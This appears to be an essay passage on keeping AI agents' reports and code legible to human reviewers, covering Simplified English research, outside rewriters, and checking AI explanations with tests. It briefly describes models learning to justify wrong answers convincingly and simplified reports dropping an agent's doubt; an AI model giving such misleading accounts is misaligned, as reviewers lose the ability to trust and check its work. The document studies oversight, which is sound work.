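Chervak, Drury and Ouellette, in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), gave 175 aircraft technicians a comprehension test on maintenance instructions. Technicians better understood instructions written in Simplified English, especially if the instructions were difficult or English was not their first language.

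The wider evidence is mixed. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) reviewed five such experiments, including this one. Only two showed a general benefit, which came from the harder documents, and none showed that people worked significantly faster. Simplification may therefore help more with an agent's report on a complicated change than with a note that it updated some packages.

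Adapting Simplified English could also lead to more errors. In an experiment by Chervak and Drury, people doing maintenance on a small engine made fewer errors with Simplified English than with the original instructions, but more with a hybrid of the two. L1nefeed's rules are also an adaptation, but they may not have the same effect.

Longer messages can be quicker to understand than shorter ones. Jahchan and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Carol Simpson in which pilots heard warnings in synthesised speech. The pilots responded about a second sooner to full sentences such as "The fuel pressure is low" than to "fuel low", even counting the extra time the sentences took to play. An agent that leaves out small words may not save its reader any time.

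Simplifying can also remove information. In one of L1nefeed's examples, an agent reports that it has updated a configuration, which "should hopefully resolve the issue". The simplified version, "This corrects the error", is easier to read but omits the agent's doubt, even though L1nefeed's rules put accuracy before style. A reviewer who saw only that version would have less reason to test the change.

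### Rewriting by someone who did not see the work

Someone who had no part in the work could rewrite an agent's report before others rely on it, as outsiders would in the proposed study of names. An AI model in a new session could do this more cheaply. For example, *Simple English*, by AminBlg, gives agents instructions for rewriting text in Simplified Technical English.

However, the rewriter can misread the report too. If she changes "active accounts" to "customers who have used their accounts recently", her wording is clear but false, and it removes a word that some readers might have questioned. She therefore needs to be able to read and run the code, and somebody who knows the project should check her version.

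Kim and Lee's translator is the nearest thing to a test of this, but it rewrote maths solutions for a model.

### Why not ask an AI to explain it?

A reviewer who can't follow some code can ask a model what it does. This often helps, especially when she knows what confuses her. But the explanation is something else she has to understand, and it may not match the code.

Suppose she shows a model the two lines that send renewal notices. It might describe them as sending a notice to every active account, which repeats the word that misled her. Or it might interpret "active" as "recently used", which would confirm her mistake. A model that opens the other file is more likely to be right, but misleading names can cause models to make mistakes too.

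Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. An explanation describes how a model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right, while a legible solution lets somebody check the answer. The difference matters because a model can learn to justify a wrong answer convincingly, as their sneaky solutions show.

Better models don't necessarily write justifications that are easier to judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two small open models through several stages of training. One model's accuracy on grade-school maths rose by 56 percentage points, but other AI models became hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training on preferences between answers, whether from people or models, could make errors harder to detect. The raters were all AI models, so the effect on human reviewers may differ.

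The reply is that people can check an explanation of code by running the code. If the model says that `active_accounts` returns only recently used accounts, the reviewer can ask for a test:

```python
def test_leaves_out_idle_accounts():
    db = database_with_account(last_login="2020-12-05", closed=False)
    assert list(active_accounts(db)) == []
```

The test creates an open account that nobody has used for six years and checks that the function leaves it out. The function returns the account, so the test fails and the explanation must be wrong. The explanation was specific enough to test, unlike "It returns the active accounts," so the reviewer didn't have to notice the ambiguity in "active" herself.

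Tests cover only the cases somebody includes. If one model writes both the explanation and the tests, it may carry the same misunderstanding into each, for instance by testing only accounts that are open and in regular use. The reviewer also has to understand what each test checks. A passing test shows that the code does what the explanation says in that case, but somebody still has to decide whether customers idle for six years should get a renewal notice.
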